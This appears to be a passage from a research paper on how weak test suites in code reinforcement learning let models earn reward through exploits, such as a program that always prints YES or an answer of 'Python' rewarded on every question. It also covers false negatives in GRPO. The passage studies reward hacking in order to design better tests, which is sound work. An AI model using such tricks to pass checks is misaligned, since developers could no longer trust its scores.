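The difference between the last two rows may explain why Zhang found so little harm and Egashira and colleagues so much. Starting `best` at 0 helps only with problems like the block problem, and a weak suite for another problem will miss a different bug. But "Python" earned a reward on every question, so each success strengthened the same habit. Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude from 58 studies that a model's ability to exploit an error matters more than how often the error occurs.

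Test suites for code can have weaknesses that let the same trick work on many problems. For example, a program that always prints YES passes every problem whose tests all expect that answer. Partial credit creates a similar weakness if programs can earn most of the reward by handling only easy inputs. A developer should therefore count the false positives and check whether those on different problems share a trick.

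This explanation is still partly a guess, because the experiments also differ in the task, the model and the length of training. Zhang's small models may not have trained long enough to find an exploit. The contest results are consistent with the MBPP result, since the better contest suites also accept more correct programs. Removing tests that rejected reasonable fixes also seemed to help on repository tasks, while adding tests to catch wrong patches made no detectable difference.

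Reducing false negatives may therefore account for more of the benefit of better tests in reinforcement learning than its small effect in fine-tuning suggests. A developer who fine-tunes on passing programs can replace a rejected correct program with another sample. In GRPO, the rejected program counts against the model or leaves its group with no learning signal. Separating the effect of fewer false negatives from that of catching more wrong programs would require training a large model on contest problems, using test suites that have the same TPR but catch different shares of wrong programs, and repeating each run several times.
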